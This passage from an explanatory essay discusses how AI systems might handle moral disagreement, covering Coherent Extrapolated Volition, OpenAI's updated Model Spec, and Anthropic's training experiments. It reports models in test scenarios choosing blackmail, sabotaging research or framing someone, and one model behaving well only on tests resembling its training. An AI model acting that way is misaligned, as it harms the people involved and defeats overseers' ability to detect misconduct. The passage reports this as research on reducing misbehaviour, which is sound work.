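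**Extrapolating what people would want on reflection** is the most ambitious option. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

In Yudkowsky's account, the strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who share them, so a weak and confused preference shared by 60% of people could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Blocking an action should take less agreement than approving it, and the more narrowly an action would steer the future, the more agreement it needs.

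Some of the disagreement about the upload would probably disappear. Many of the 45 may want to keep it because they think it could have experiences, and better knowledge might settle that question. But others might want to keep it even if it feels nothing, as people keep a father's ashes. If the extrapolated wishes still diverged, Yudkowsky's rule would stop the AI from deleting it. For the 55 who wanted it gone, holding back would be no more neutral than deleting, because the file would stay.

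The rule might also apply very often. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments, people who thought longer about population sizes did not agree more, and philosophers were no closer to agreement on the trolley problem after eleven years. This evidence is weak, because Yudkowsky had in mind far more than a minute's thought or a decade of academic life. The more serious problem is that nobody could check the result. If the AI reported that wiser versions of everyone would approve of something that now seems monstrous, people today could not tell whether this was a moral discovery or a programming error.

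A chatbot can combine these options. It might describe the spread of opinion when it gives advice, look for a compromise when it acts, and ask someone when there is time. But choosing when to use each option is itself a moral decision, and people may disagree about it.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

Some developers now try to prepare models for new cases by teaching them why an answer is right. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the company's guidance around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and caring about those affected. OpenAI wants models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company describes faithfulness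 to human intent as the foundation, and users direct a model only within limits set by OpenAI and each application's developers. This approach combines shared principles with a form of deferring to people.

Anthropic has tested whether teaching reasons helps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material:

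| Training material | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
| Similar scenarios in which the model simply behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| A much larger set of scenarios with explanations | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. It also used 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct was 19%.

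Training on scenarios that resemble a test can also produce good behavior on the test that doesn't carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues found that, in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Training on advice carried over better, and the model trained this way misbehaved least of those they compared on a broader automated assessment.

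These experiments also had an agreed right answer, because hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer. They show that teaching a model reasons can help it apply an accepted verdict in a strange setting, which is useful for cases like the theft on Mars, where only the setting is new. They don't show what a model will do when the reasons conflict and people weigh them differently. Someone also has to choose which reasons to teach, and Anthropic chose them in these experiments.

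In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects that many of the new examples in OpenAI's new document have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If Ana and Ben both studied an example in which honesty, kindness and the law all favor the same reply, neither would learn how to weigh the three when they conflict.
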